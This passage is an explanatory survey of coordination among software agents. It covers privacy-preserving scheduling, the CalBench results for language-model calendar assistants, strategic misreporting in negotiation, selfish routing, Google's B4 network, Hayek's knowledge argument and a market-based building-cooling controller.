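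To pick the best slot, the servers would also have to compare four such sums without revealing them, which takes more complex protocols. Even then, the result may reveal private information. If only two people took part and the servers published the sum, each could subtract their own cost and find the other's.

Yokoo, Suzuki and Hirayama built a method of this kind for constraint problems. Each agent encrypts its constraints, and the agents take turns shuffling the names of the possible values so that nobody knows which is which. Several servers then run an ordinary backtracking search on the disguised problem. Each server that helps decrypt holds only a share of the key. Each agent learns only its own part of the solution and what it can infer from that part. In the meeting example, the leak would fall to 3, the amount that follows from the chosen slot alone.

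People may want to hide more than the constraints. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (Léauté and Faltings, 2014) distinguishes four kinds of privacy.

| Kind | What stays hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent privacy | Who is taking part | A chief executive is arranging one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a second company. The journalist could guess that a merger is coming. |
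| Topology privacy | Which constraints exist | A constraint between an airline and an airport shows where the airline plans to fly. |
| Constraint privacy | What the constraints are | The times when somebody is free |
| Decision privacy | The chosen solution | The time of a meeting, hidden from people who are not attending |

Three algorithms based on DPOP offer different levels of privacy. P-DPOP⁺ is the starting point. P³ᐟ²-DPOP⁺ hides decisions better but takes more computation, and P²-DPOP⁺ also improves the protection of constraints. One reason for using DPOP is that its running time doesn't depend on how hard the constraints are to satisfy. In a trial-and-error search, a long run suggests that the participants have little free time, even if every message is unreadable.

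This protection slows computation. DPOP's tables can already grow exponentially, as in any variable elimination method, and the private versions add cryptographic work. Savaux and colleagues note that cryptographic methods are usually slower and may need outside servers, so they may be impractical for some tasks.

The guarantees also assume that agents are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the messages. The guarantees do not prevent an agent from entering false costs.

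In January 2008, Danish farmers used secure computation to trade contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar-beet processor. A farmer's bids could reveal how profitable the farm was, information Danisco might have used in later negotiations. About 1,200 farmers submitted encrypted bids. Danisco, the growers' association and a research project jointly computed the market price, but none of them could read the individual bids. Bogetoft and colleagues, who reported on the auction in 2009, called it the first large-scale practical use of the technique.

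The auction was a central calculation in the sense that all the bids went into one computation that produced one price. Privacy therefore rules out collecting readable data in one place, but it does not necessarily rule out making a single decision from everyone's data. Each person still needs a program that holds and encrypts their data. These programs do not need goals of their own and could all be designed to minimize total cost.

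Secure computation needs inputs that a fixed procedure can handle, such as bids or tables of costs. But people give calendar assistants instructions in ordinary language, and assistants that run on language models usually negotiate in messages the other agents can read.

### Language models with private calendars

CalBench, which Zou and colleagues published in May 2026, tests how well such assistants schedule meetings. In each of its 90 tasks, five agents each have a private calendar with 16 slots and must arrange five meetings one after another, each involving three of them. The calendars start between 60% and 100% full of errands, some of which the agents cannot move. In half the tasks, moving any errand carries a penalty of 1. In the other half the penalty is 1, 2 or 3, which the agents see as 1, 10 or 100, because smaller differences had little effect on models' choices in trial runs.

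The agents first exchange messages and may also ask somebody outside the meeting to move a previously booked appointment. Each participant then separately writes the meeting into its own calendar. The meeting counts as booked only if all three chose the same slot and the meetings already booked still fit. For comparison, a conventional solver with access to every calendar computes the lowest possible cost.

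The table shows the results for seven models. "Excess" is the average extra cost to an agent's user per task, compared with the central solver's schedule for the same booked meetings. The first figure in each cell is for equal costs and the second for varied costs.

| Model | Meetings booked | Excess | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% / 84.2% | 0.26 / 0.43 | 13.68 / 12.85 |
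| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% / 81.7% | 0.44 / 0.36 | 8.87 / 8.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% / 78.5% | 0.25 / 0.59 | 8.90 / 7.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% / 76.8% | 0.40 / 1.49 | 5.38 / 4.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% / 77.0% | 0.44 / 0.24 | 5.30 / 3.49 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% / 79.3% | 0.40 / 0.53 | 10.49 / 8.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% / 84.4% | 0.18 / 0.38 | 19.18 / 15.27 |

A low excess can be misleading when a model books few meetings, because a meeting that is never booked causes no disruption. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest excess with varied costs but failed to book almost a quarter of its meetings. Even among agents that booked all their meetings, 26% caused some avoidable cost. Sending more messages did not reliably help.

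The main results come from teams that mix different models, so a model's score also depends on its teammates. (An appendix describes the teams as made up of a single model, which does not fit the rest of the paper.)

To estimate leakage, the researchers asked each agent after every meeting how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed. They counted only changes towards the truth and subtracted a fixed allowance for information that the task required. This probably underestimates the leakage. Another language model that read the same messages found about 70% more. The agent that spoke first about a meeting leaked more than those that followed (4.71 against 3.78), with no clear difference in cost. Position also mattered in Greenstadt and colleagues' chains.

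Zou and colleagues also ran four conventional protocols without language models. They calculated leakage differently for these protocols, so the scores are comparable only with one another.

| Protocol | What the agents reveal | Meetings booked | Excess | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | Their cost for every slot, to one participant | 100% / 100% | 0.26 / 0.32 | 12.40 / 12.40 |
| DSM-welfare | Scores for up to 12 proposed slots at a time | 100% / 99.1% | 0.27 / 0.46 | 25.05 / 23.55 |
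| DSM-private | Scores for one or two proposed slots at a time | 45.8% / 48.9% | 0.98 / 2.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SD-MAP | Yes or no to one slot at a time | 62.2% / 63.1% | 1.68 / 3.64 | 0.12 / 0.08 |

In IMAP, the organiser acts as a central controller for a single meeting. It collects the other participants' costs and picks the slot with the lowest cost. IMAP booked every meeting, which no language model did, and it leaked about half as much private information as the bargaining in DSM-welfare. One reason is that the organiser in DSM-welfare reveals its own free slots with every set of offers, while the organiser in IMAP reveals only the slot it chooses. The two protocols that revealed least failed to book many meetings. In principle, secure computation could choose the slot in IMAP without revealing the costs to anyone, but CalBench does not test this.

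### When silence makes the outcome less fair

Zou and colleagues also measured how evenly the agents shared the extra costs. They scored this by the distance between each agent's extra burden and its group's average, so a lower score is fairer. With varied costs, GPT-5.4 Mini had one of the lowest leakage scores but the worst fairness score, 1.376. The other models scored between 0.627 and 0.964 on fairness.

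One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that the researchers compared, against 29.2% for the other models. It proposed slots about as often as they did and reported its availability at least as often. The instructions prohibited all the agents from revealing exact costs but allowed them to describe a slot as difficult, for example.

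In the original meeting table, slots 3 and 4 look equally good when Ana's costs are left out, and they still do if her agent reports only that she could manage any slot. If the others then choose slot 4, Ana bears 9 of the total cost of 12. If her agent had added that slot 4 would be very difficult, they could have chosen slot 3, where her cost is 2. This would have revealed something about her calendar, but much less than her full row of costs.

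Protecting privacy does not always have this effect. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less than GPT-5.4 Mini with varied costs and had the best fairness score. The effect depends on which facts an agent withholds. Other agents often don't need to know the reason for an appointment, but they can't share a burden fairly without knowing how large it is.

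## Agents that share a goal and agents that serve their own

Large problems, slow networks and private calendars can hinder agents even when they want the same result. When agents want different results, each one also has to judge whether the others are reporting truthfully and will keep their promises.

Victor Lesser, who built the vehicle-tracking testbed with Corkill, used factory scheduling to illustrate the difference. Programs that schedule work for different departments of one manufacturer should all serve the company's interests, whereas programs for two separate manufacturers each serve the interests of their own.

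Suppose a pump factory needs motors by Tuesday, and the motor plant can deliver them only by running a late shift. The shift costs the motor plant $300 and saves the pump factory $1,000 in lost production. If one company owns both, the motor plant's scheduler should run the shift, because the company gains $700. If the motor plant is a separate company, its scheduler should refuse unless the pump factory pays at least $300. It also has a reason to claim that the shift would cost $900, so that the pump factory pays more.

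The two cases have the same machines, deadline and division of information, and differ only in ownership. A description of the technical problem therefore doesn't show whether the agents solving it will share a goal or serve their own.

### Three tests and their gaps

Durfee and Rosenschein examined three ways to tell the two kinds of system apart: whether the agents are benevolent, whether they have common goals, and whether one designer built them all.

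Benevolent agents want to help one another whenever they can, but they can still coordinate badly. The bidders in the Contract Net were benevolent, and they sometimes left urgent tasks undone. Durfee and Rosenschein compare such agents to people who try to be helpful and end up falling over each other. Selfish agents can also coordinate well, since they will help when they gain by it, so how well agents coordinate doesn't show whether they are benevolent or selfish.

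A common goal would explain why agents are benevolent, but people can share one goal and disagree about another. For example, a union and an employer can both want to sign a contract but disagree about its terms. The test doesn't specify which goal counts.

The single-designer test seems to cover the other two. A designer who wants the whole system to work will give the agents compatible goals and make them helpful. The designer can also put the agents' preferences on the same scale, so that adding them up makes sense.

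It is hard to decide how much the designer has to specify. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied "social laws", rules that every agent in a system must obey, just as drivers must keep to one side of the road. The legislature that writes such laws is in a sense a common designer, but the drivers still choose their own destinations, and new drivers with different plans can join at any time. Durfee and Rosenschein found no clear point at which shared rules turn independent agents into a team.

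### Why watching the agents may not settle it

Agents that share a goal and agents that serve their own can behave the same way. For example, a warehouse robot may stop to let another pass because both are trying to get all the parcels out on time, or only because a collision would delay its own parcels.

An observer learns more when the two goals would lead to different actions. If stopping for ten seconds would save the other robot a minute, a team member should stop and a selfish robot should drive on. Driving on is still weak evidence of selfishness, because a team member that doesn't know the other robot is in a hurry will also drive on. Durfee and Rosenschein concluded that an observer has to examine the agents' internal goals or find out how people designed the system.

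Durfee and Rosenschein still thought the distinction useful for choosing methods. One of their examples is a program that manages a computer network and tries to minimize users' complaints. If the designers control the whole implementation, they can use methods from distributed problem solving. In an open system, where outsiders' agents come and go and standard protocols are fragile or missing, Durfee and Rosenschein recommend starting from the agents' own preferences and abilities and letting the rules of interaction develop from those.

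### False reports in the meeting example

If Ana, Ben and Cleo all report their scores honestly, the central controller picks slot 3, which leaves Ana 2 points worse off. Suppose scores can go up to 12, and Ana's agent guesses that the other two will be honest.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true costs | 0 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Ana's report | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Total that the controller sees | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
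| True total | 14 | 10 | 5 | 12 |

The controller now picks slot 1. Ana's cost falls from 2 to 0, but Ben's rises from 2 to 8 and Cleo's from 1 to 6, so the true total rises from 5 to 14. The controller received every message and calculated correctly. An agent that wanted the lowest total would have no reason to tell this lie, because it nearly triples the total.

Ben's agent can also report false costs. If it reports 12, 12, 12 and 0, and Ana's false report doesn't change, the totals become 18, 26, 25 and 15. The meeting moves to slot 4, which costs Ana 9. Her agent would have done better to report that slot 3 cost her nothing and slot 4 cost her 12. The meeting would then have gone to slot 3, with a total of 13 against 15 for slot 4.

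The best lie therefore depends on what the other agents will report, so self-interested agents have a reason to spend effort guessing those reports. Payments can sometimes remove the gain from lying. Replacing the controller with direct negotiation among the three agents would not make them honest, because each could tell the others the same false scores.

A separate problem is that agents may refuse to carry out a plan. The controller in the factory example might know exactly what the late shift costs and still be unable to make another company run it. A controller that depends on self-interested agents can choose only among plans they are willing to carry out, and these may not include the best plan for the group.

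### "Deals among Rational Agents"

Rosenschein and Genesereth addressed this situation in a 1985 paper. According to the Hebrew University's account of its early research, they coined the term "benevolent agents" there for the parts of earlier systems, which researchers had simply assumed to share a common interest.

The paper treats an encounter as a game in which each agent's payoff depends on what both agents do. Before they act, the agents can exchange offers and make binding promises. They can reach a deal without caring about each other's goals, as long as each prefers the deal to what it expects without one.

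For example, two delivery firms share a yard with two gates, and each firm decides whether to clear the snow from one of them. A firm pays 3 to clear a gate, and each clear gate is worth 2 to each firm.

| | Firm B clears | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A clears | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| Firm A does not | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Neither gains |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it leaves its gate alone, and the same is true of B, so two selfish firms without a deal clear neither gate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms can make a binding deal to clear both gates, each gains 1, so both should accept. Two agents that wanted the highest total would clear both gates without a deal, because clearing each gate costs 3 and brings in 4 across the two firms.

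The promises have to be binding, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise after the other had cleared its gate. A court or another authority has to enforce them, so even agents that negotiate freely may depend on a central body.

### Hiding a letter

Even when promises are binding, an agent can still lie before the deal about what it needs. Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied this with two agents that deliver letters. Their 1994 book collected nine years of research on such negotiations.

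In one of their examples, a circular road is 8 units long. The post office is at point 0, and the other stops are at points 1 to 7. Agent A has letters for stops 1 and 5, and agent B has one for stop 4. Both agents must return to the post office, and only distance matters, because extra letters weigh nothing.

Each agent alone would have to travel 8 units. One agent can deliver all three letters in a single 8-unit trip around the circle. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes, and each travels an average of 4 units.

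Suppose A hides the letter for stop 1. A now seems to need only a 6-unit trip to stop 5 and back, so it can refuse any deal that sends it around the whole circle. B has to travel 8 units anyway, so it loses nothing by taking A's visible letter, and this is the only division of the letters that saves any distance. A then travels 2 units to deliver the hidden letter.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy was to have the agents toss a weighted coin to decide which one delivers everything the two have declared. The odds are set to maximise the product of the two agents' apparent savings. If *p* is the probability that A goes, A appears to save 6 − 8*p* and B saves 8*p*, so the product is largest when *p* is 3/8. If A goes, it passes stop 1 on its way around, but if B goes, A still has to make the 2-unit trip.

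| | A's expected distance | B's expected distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Both honest | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A hides a letter, no weighted coin | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| A hides a letter, weighted coin | 4.25 | 5 | 9.25 |

With the weighted coin, hiding the letter leaves A a quarter of a unit worse off, so a selfish agent should declare it. But the weighted coin does not work against every lie. On some road networks, an agent can gain by inventing a delivery, and it can quickly write a letter if it has to prove that one exists.

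Durfee and Rosenschein saw a possible division of labour in research like this. Researchers who study self-interested agents can look for rules that make honesty and reliability worthwhile. Researchers in distributed problem solving can then assume that agents are honest and reliable, and work on getting a job done.

### The cost of selfish choice

Selfish agents can also do worse than a central controller when they are all honest and fully informed. Suppose many drivers have to get from one town to another by one of two roads. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes *x* hours if a fraction *x* of the drivers use it.

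The short road never takes more than an hour, so no driver has a reason to take the long one. If everybody takes the short road, *x* is 1 and the trip takes everybody an hour. A controller that sent half the drivers each way would get half of them there in an hour and the other half in 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, and nobody would arrive later than before. But each driver on the long road could save almost 30 minutes by switching, so the arrangement would not last if drivers chose for themselves.

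The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a case of this kind in 1920, and researchers now call the two roads Pigou's network. The loss arises because drivers consider their own travel time but ignore the delay they cause to others. When half the traffic is on the short road, one more driver there travels for half an hour and adds a combined half hour to everybody else's journeys. That driver adds an hour to total travel time, the same as on the long road, so an even split is best.

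Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, asked how large this loss can be in any road or computer network. They divided the total travel time when everybody takes their fastest route by the lowest total a controller could achieve. Papadimitriou had named this ratio the "price of anarchy". In Pigou's network it is 1 divided by ¾, or 4/3.

They proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if the delay on every road is linear, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the number of cars. This holds for networks of any size, with any number of starting points and destinations, so no network with linear delays has a higher ratio than the two-road example. If no road has a fixed time and every delay is simply proportional to traffic, selfish choice adds no delay.

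The bound disappears if roads can clog suddenly. The table shows Pigou's network when the time on the short road is a higher power of *x*, so that the road stays fast until it is nearly full.

| Hours on the short road | Average if drivers choose | Best average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 0.750 | 1.3 |
| *x*¹⁰ | 1 | 0.285 | 3.5 |
| *x*¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

With *x*¹⁰, a controller would send about 21% of the drivers by the long road, and the other 79% would arrive in under six minutes. Drivers who choose for themselves still fill the short road until it takes an hour. The ratio has no upper limit as the power rises.

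Roughgarden and Tardos also found that, however sharply the delays rise, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than a perfect controller would need to move twice as many drivers through the same network. This result assumes that each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. It does not hold in general for a few large users who must each send everything by a single route.

Braess discovered that adding a road can even make selfish drivers slower. Suppose two routes lead to a city, each made up of a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. Half the drivers take each route, and everyone needs an hour and a half. Then somebody builds a very fast link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern narrow road.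 A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so all the drivers now take both narrow roads and the link, and everyone needs two hours. A central controller could avoid this delay by leaving the link unused.

Sometimes a planner can reduce the loss without giving drivers orders. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* reduces the price of anarchy to below 4/3 by adding delays to some roads, even though the added delays count towards travel time.

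These results compare selfish drivers with an ideal controller that needs no time or money to collect information and compute routes. If delays rise linearly with traffic, ideal control can reduce total travel time by at most a quarter, so a real controller would not be worth having if the time and money it used outweighed that saving. Where delays rise steeply, control may save much more travel time.

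### Where the conflict comes from

The drivers have different goals because they are different people. Agents can also conflict for reasons unrelated to whom they serve.

The clearest reason for agents to have different goals is that they serve different principals. Dafoe and colleagues call the resulting problems "horizontal", because several principals' preferences should count, and contrast them with "vertical" problems between one person and a machine that is supposed to do what that person wants. Research on AI alignment deals mostly with vertical problems. Even if it succeeds completely, so that each agent has the same interests as its principal, two agents can still be on opposite sides, as two good lawyers can.

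A designer can also create conflict by giving each agent a local goal. Suppose one company owns both the pump factory and the motor plant, and its manager judges each scheduler only on its own department's costs. The motor plant's scheduler will then refuse the late shift, which loses the company $700. Local goals are tempting because a department can measure its own costs without waiting for anyone else's figures. But the manager can end this conflict at any time by judging both schedulers on the company's total cost. (Some designers assign competing goals on purpose, in order to run a market among the agents.)

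Agents with a common goal may also disagree about how to reach it. Two robots looking for a missing person may disagree about whether to search the cellar if only one of them has heard a noise there. Telling the other robot about the noise may be enough to settle the matter. An observer can mistake such a disagreement for self-interest, especially if a robot that is sure it is right exaggerates its evidence to persuade the other.

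To find the source of a conflict, a developer can ask whether the agents would still disagree if they had the same information. If not, the problem is communication. If they would, the developer can then ask whether one person or organisation has the authority to change the agents' goals.

A conflict between principals is the only kind that comes from outside the system's design. No programmer can remove Ben's preference for slot 4 or a motor company's wish to make a profit. But such a conflict doesn't determine how many agents there should be, because one central calculation can serve people with opposing interests, as the Danish sugar-beet auction did.

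### Internet routing

The internet has both kinds of control. It consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that belong to telephone companies, universities, governments and other organisations. They connect using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach and the networks along the way. A neighbour that receives several routes to the same address chooses one by its own rules, which it can keep private, and decides which of its other neighbours to pass it on to. It may choose a longer route because its contracts make that one cheaper, or decline to carry traffic between two networks that don't pay it.

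Suppose network A has to deliver a video to a customer of network B, and the two networks connect in both London and New York. Handing over the video in London costs A 1 unit and B 5 units. Handing it over in New York costs A 4 units and B 1 unit. The total is lower in New York, at 5 units rather than 6, but A chooses London because its own cost is lower there. Engineers call this hot-potato routing, because each network gets rid of the traffic as soon as it can.

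Google has one network of each kind. Its public network exchanges traffic with other organisations' networks. Its private network, B4, carries data between its own data centres, such as backup copies of users' emails. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2013) describe in *B4* how a central service decides which paths this traffic takes and how much of it each path carries.

They explain why this was feasible. Google controlled the applications, the servers and the local networks at both ends, so it could measure demand and limit it at the source. It expected to connect no more than a few dozen data centres. The applications that used the most capacity were large copying jobs, which can slow down for a while when a cable fails. Thousands of applications competed for capacity on B4, but they all belonged to one company, which could rank them.

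Operators of long-distance networks usually keep their links only 30–40% full on average, so that the spare capacity can absorb failures. According to Jain and colleagues, B4's links were on average 70% full over long periods, and many ran at close to 100%. Central control was only part of the reason, because a network that mostly carries copying jobs that can wait needs less spare capacity than one that serves the public, whoever controls it.

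Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of central planning. Jain and colleagues calculated from a day of real traffic that B4's central service could carry 14% more on average than if all the traffic took the shortest path. They point out that an average can hide the main benefit, which comes at busy times and during failures. For instance, a weekly job might need half the capacity of the shortest path for eight hours. Moving it to another path would improve average use by only 5%, but would halve the capacity that Google has to install.

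The 14% is measured against a simple rule inside one company's network rather than against rival networks with their own policies, so it is not an estimate of what the internet loses through selfish routing.

B4 also used BGP internally, between clusters of servers and the sites that connected them. Google chose it partly because its engineers knew it and partly because it keeps problems in one area from spreading. So a protocol that suits independent organisations can also be useful between parts of a single one, and its use does not show that those parts have different owners.

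Central control had its own failures. During a planned move of equipment at B4's largest site, somebody accidentally gave a new switch the same identification number as an existing one. The two switches sent out contradictory descriptions of the network, and the resulting flood of messages delayed the routine signals that show switches are working. Restarting the control servers did not help, because the heavy load exposed a hidden software fault. The system recovered only after operators moved all traffic away from the site and turned off central planning, falling back on the ordinary shortest-path routing they had kept in place. Jain and colleagues note that Google's public network also had failures in the same period.

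### How B4 became a hierarchy

B4's traffic grew a hundredfold over the next five years, and Google began using it for services that could tolerate far less downtime. Hong, Mandal and colleagues (2018), in *B4 and After*, report that the central planner became a bottleneck. Google had been adding capacity by building new sites next to old ones, and the planner's running time rose faster than the number of sites. After a failure, the network could drop traffic until the planner found new paths.

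Google therefore divided each new site into several "supernodes", groups of switches that each count as one unit. The central planner now works out how much traffic should go between sites, and a separate calculation, which takes less than a second, spreads it over the supernodes at each site. Planning for all the supernodes at once would have taken 188 times as long as this two-level method.

Google also divided control within each site. In the old design, one controller managed a whole site, and a fault in it could damage all the traffic passing through. In the new design, each supernode has its own controller, so a fault affects only part of the site.

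Over the five years, B4's availability rose from 99% to 99.99%. In a 30-day month, this cuts the time a connection falls short of its promised service from about seven hours to about four minutes. Google also replaced much of the hardware and changed how the switches forward traffic in the same period, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the hierarchy alone.

Splitting the problem into levels could waste capacity. Hong and colleagues give the example of a site with two supernodes. One can send 10 units of traffic to the next site, but the other can send only 2 because some links have failed. The planner treats the site as a single point, and traffic arrives evenly divided between the supernodes, so the site can accept only 4 units, 2 for each. Google added short links between the supernodes so that the weaker one could pass its surplus to the stronger, which lets the site in the example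 accept all 12 units. On a typical connection between sites, this reduced the capacity lost by planning in two levels to 0.6%.

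## Prices and payments in place of central orders

Google can plan its private network centrally because it owns the network and can measure the traffic. In an economy, millions of people own the resources and know the relevant facts. They coordinate largely through prices, without a central planner.

### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The best-known defence of this arrangement is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek. He was answering economists who thought a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently.

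Hayek agreed that if one mind had all the facts, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. He objected that the facts are never all in one place. A shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships knows which ship has room this week. A planning board works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter a great deal for a particular decision. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

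That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided enough information. In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because a source of supply disappeared or because somebody found a new use for it. The people who use tin don't need to know which. Suppose the price rises from $20 to $30 a kilo. A can maker that earns $25 from each kilo stops buying, while an electronics firm that earns $60 carries on. Each firm only has to compare the price with what it earns from a kilo, and the remaining tin goes where it is worth more.

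Hayek also observed that a single mind with all the data would need something like prices. Without a number for each resource's importance, it would have to rework the whole plan after every small change. So prices can help with calculation even when one owner controls everything. Separate decision-makers become important when the facts behind the prices are scattered.

Prices also give people a reason to act. The can maker saves tin because buying it would lose money, not because it cares about the electronics firm. Agents that share a goal already have a reason to help each other, so they need only the information in a price.

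### Whether AI could gather the knowledge

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and process far more data than any human manager. A café manager may once have known best what the neighbourhood liked, but a program with detailed sales records from every branch may now predict this better.

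Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, who decide how much effort to put into things like learning local tastes. Whoever owns a café can still earn something from it if the two sides fall out, so ownership makes effort more worthwhile. Central ownership has a different advantage, because headquarters can coordinate the cafés. If it can process *K* of *N* similar cafés, central ownership is better whenever

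λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value (before coordination) that a manager could obtain alone. With ten cafés, α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can process only five of them, λ has to exceed about 2.5. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, it only has to exceed about 1.24. (Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

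This result assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, giving the managers their own cafés is the better choice in the same model, as Hayek would have expected.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retailing has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The cookie chain is better evidence than the rise in market share, because a large firm can still leave many decisions to its branches. Most of that rise also came before the kind of AI that the argument is about.

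In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI could move knowledge the other way. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-explain knowledge, such as how to run marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while many local tasks are already written down in a manual. A café owner with a capable AI system might forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. Goldfarb also expects the technology to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did.

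Another objection is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people try things. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou argues that prediction differs from discovery, and that a simulated price is not a market price because nobody has risked money on it. According to a 2025 article in an IMF magazine, Soviet planners could manage standardised production but did badly when technology was uncertain, while inventors in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that were running many experiments at once.

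Some AI developers, such as Thinking Machines, side with Hayek. The company wrote that gathering knowledge for "a centralized intelligence" faces the same difficulty as central planning (quoted from *The Wall Street Journal* by the economics blogger DBx, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case is strong where sensors or sales records already capture the relevant facts. A central program can also run experiments, as online shops do when they test prices, so discovery doesn't always require separate owners. But better computing doesn't give people a reason to be honest. A manager whose bonus depends on beating a sales forecast can give even a very capable system a low estimate. Zou lists truthful reporting and the gaming of targets among the problems that remain.

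### A market for cold air

Designers can also use prices inside a single computer system. In 1968 Sutherland proposed an auction for time on a shared computer, in which users with more important projects would get larger budgets. In the 1990s Michael Wellman and colleagues developed the approach into "market-oriented programming", in which a designer writes agents that trade with one another. Because the designer can program the agents to behave as economic theory assumes, it matters less if the theory describes real people badly.

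Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater used such a market to control the air conditioning in an office building, and reported that it worked better than conventional controllers. They argued that a central controller with a perfect model of the building could in principle do best, but that such a model is seldom available. In *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, Ygge and Akkermans (1999) rebuilt the system in simulation to find out why the market had done well.

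Their building has 100 offices, 25 on each side, along a pipe that carries cold air. Each office can use at most half of the cooling that reaches it, and the rest flows on to the next. The outdoor temperature varies between 22 and 35 °C, and the sun heats the east, south and west sides at different times of day.

The conventional system gives each office its own controller. Every minute, the controller changes the office's cooling in proportion to the gap between the actual temperature and the target. When cooling was unlimited, this kept an office within 0.06 °C of its target of 20 °C. Ygge and Akkermans then limited the supply to 140 units for the whole building, although each controller could request up to 3 units. Offices near the start of the pipe took what they needed, which left too little for those near the end.

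In Huberman and Clearwater's market, each office has an agent that trades cooling. The agent offers to sell cooling if its office is cool compared with the rest of the building, and to buy it if the office is warm. An auctioneer sets the price at which supply and demand match most closely.

Huberman and Clearwater scored each system by the standard deviation of the gaps between actual and target office temperatures, which measures how unevenly the offices missed their targets. In a simulation of 3 to 7 p.m., the auction's score was at most a tenth of the independent controllers' score. Ygge and Akkermans reproduced this result.

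### Why the system worked better without its auction

Ygge and Akkermans then removed parts of the market one at a time. They first took out the agents' money, then gave all sellers the same asking price and all buyers the same higher bid, whatever the temperature. Neither change made a difference. Finally they removed the auction, so that each agent made the change it would have offered to trade, and the score became about ten times better.

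The agents could manage without an auction because they already had the information it was supposed to provide. Each agent calculated its bid from the temperatures and targets of all the offices. The independent controllers had none of this information, so the original comparison changed both the method of coordination and the information available to the controllers.

The auction did harm because of how the agents calculated the amounts they traded. Suppose two offices have a target of 20 °C, and one is at 19 °C and the other at 21 °C. The cool office offers an amount proportional to 20/19 − 1, or 0.053, and the warm one requests an amount proportional to 1 − 20/21, or 0.048, so supply is about 10% larger than demand. In the full building, this excess left many cool offices unable to sell, so they stayed cooler than the rest and made the score worse. Without the auction, a cool office could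 reduce its cooling whether or not another office wanted more.

But when an office gives up cooling that no other office takes, the building gets warmer on average, and the score did not include the average temperature. Three offices at 19, 20 and 21 °C have a standard deviation of about 0.8, while three offices at 30 °C have a standard deviation of 0, which is a perfect score even though they are all 10 degrees too hot. Ygge and Akkermans called the version without an auction "pathological" for this reason, and their later designs did not let a system improve its score by leaving cooling unused.

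They then gave the conventional controllers the same kind of information as the market agents. Each controller compared its office's gap from the target with the average gap in the building:

change in cooling = β × [(temperature − target) − (average temperature − average target)],

where β sets how strongly the controller reacts. An office that is 3 degrees too warm in a building that is on average 1 degree too warm gets extra cooling for the remaining 2 degrees. The changes add up to zero, so the offices share the available cooling without reducing the total. This standard method also scored about ten times better than Huberman and Clearwater's auction, and it was much easier to analyse.

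Ygge and Akkermans call this central control because it needs data from the whole building. Each office could still have its own controller, as long as something collected the temperatures and sent back the average.

### A market that uses only local data

Ygge and Akkermans also designed a better market, in which an agent knows only its own temperature and target. The agent first works out the change in cooling that an independent controller would make, φ = β × (temperature − target). Its utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, is

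−*a*² × (actual change − φ)² + money,

where *a* reflects how strongly the office's temperature responds to cooling. At a price *p*, the agent therefore wants a change of φ − *p*/(2*a*²). It sends this formula to an auctioneer, which looks for the price at which all the changes add up to zero.

The table shows how this works for three offices with a target of 20 °C, with *a* and β both set to 1.

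| Office | Temperature | Change wanted at price 0 | At price 1 | At price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 °C | +3 | +2.5 | +2 |
| B | 21 °C | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C | 19 °C | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Total | | +3 | +1.5 | 0 |

The average temperature is 21 °C. Office A is 2 degrees above the average, office B is at the average, and office C is 2 degrees below it. The price settles at 2, and office C gives up 2 units of cooling to office A. The controller with building-wide data would make the same transfer.

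If all the offices respond alike, the price is 2*a*² times the average of the changes the agents want. Each agent then ends up with its own φ minus the average φ, which is also the building-wide controller's formula. The two methods therefore get identical scores, as Ygge and Akkermans proved.

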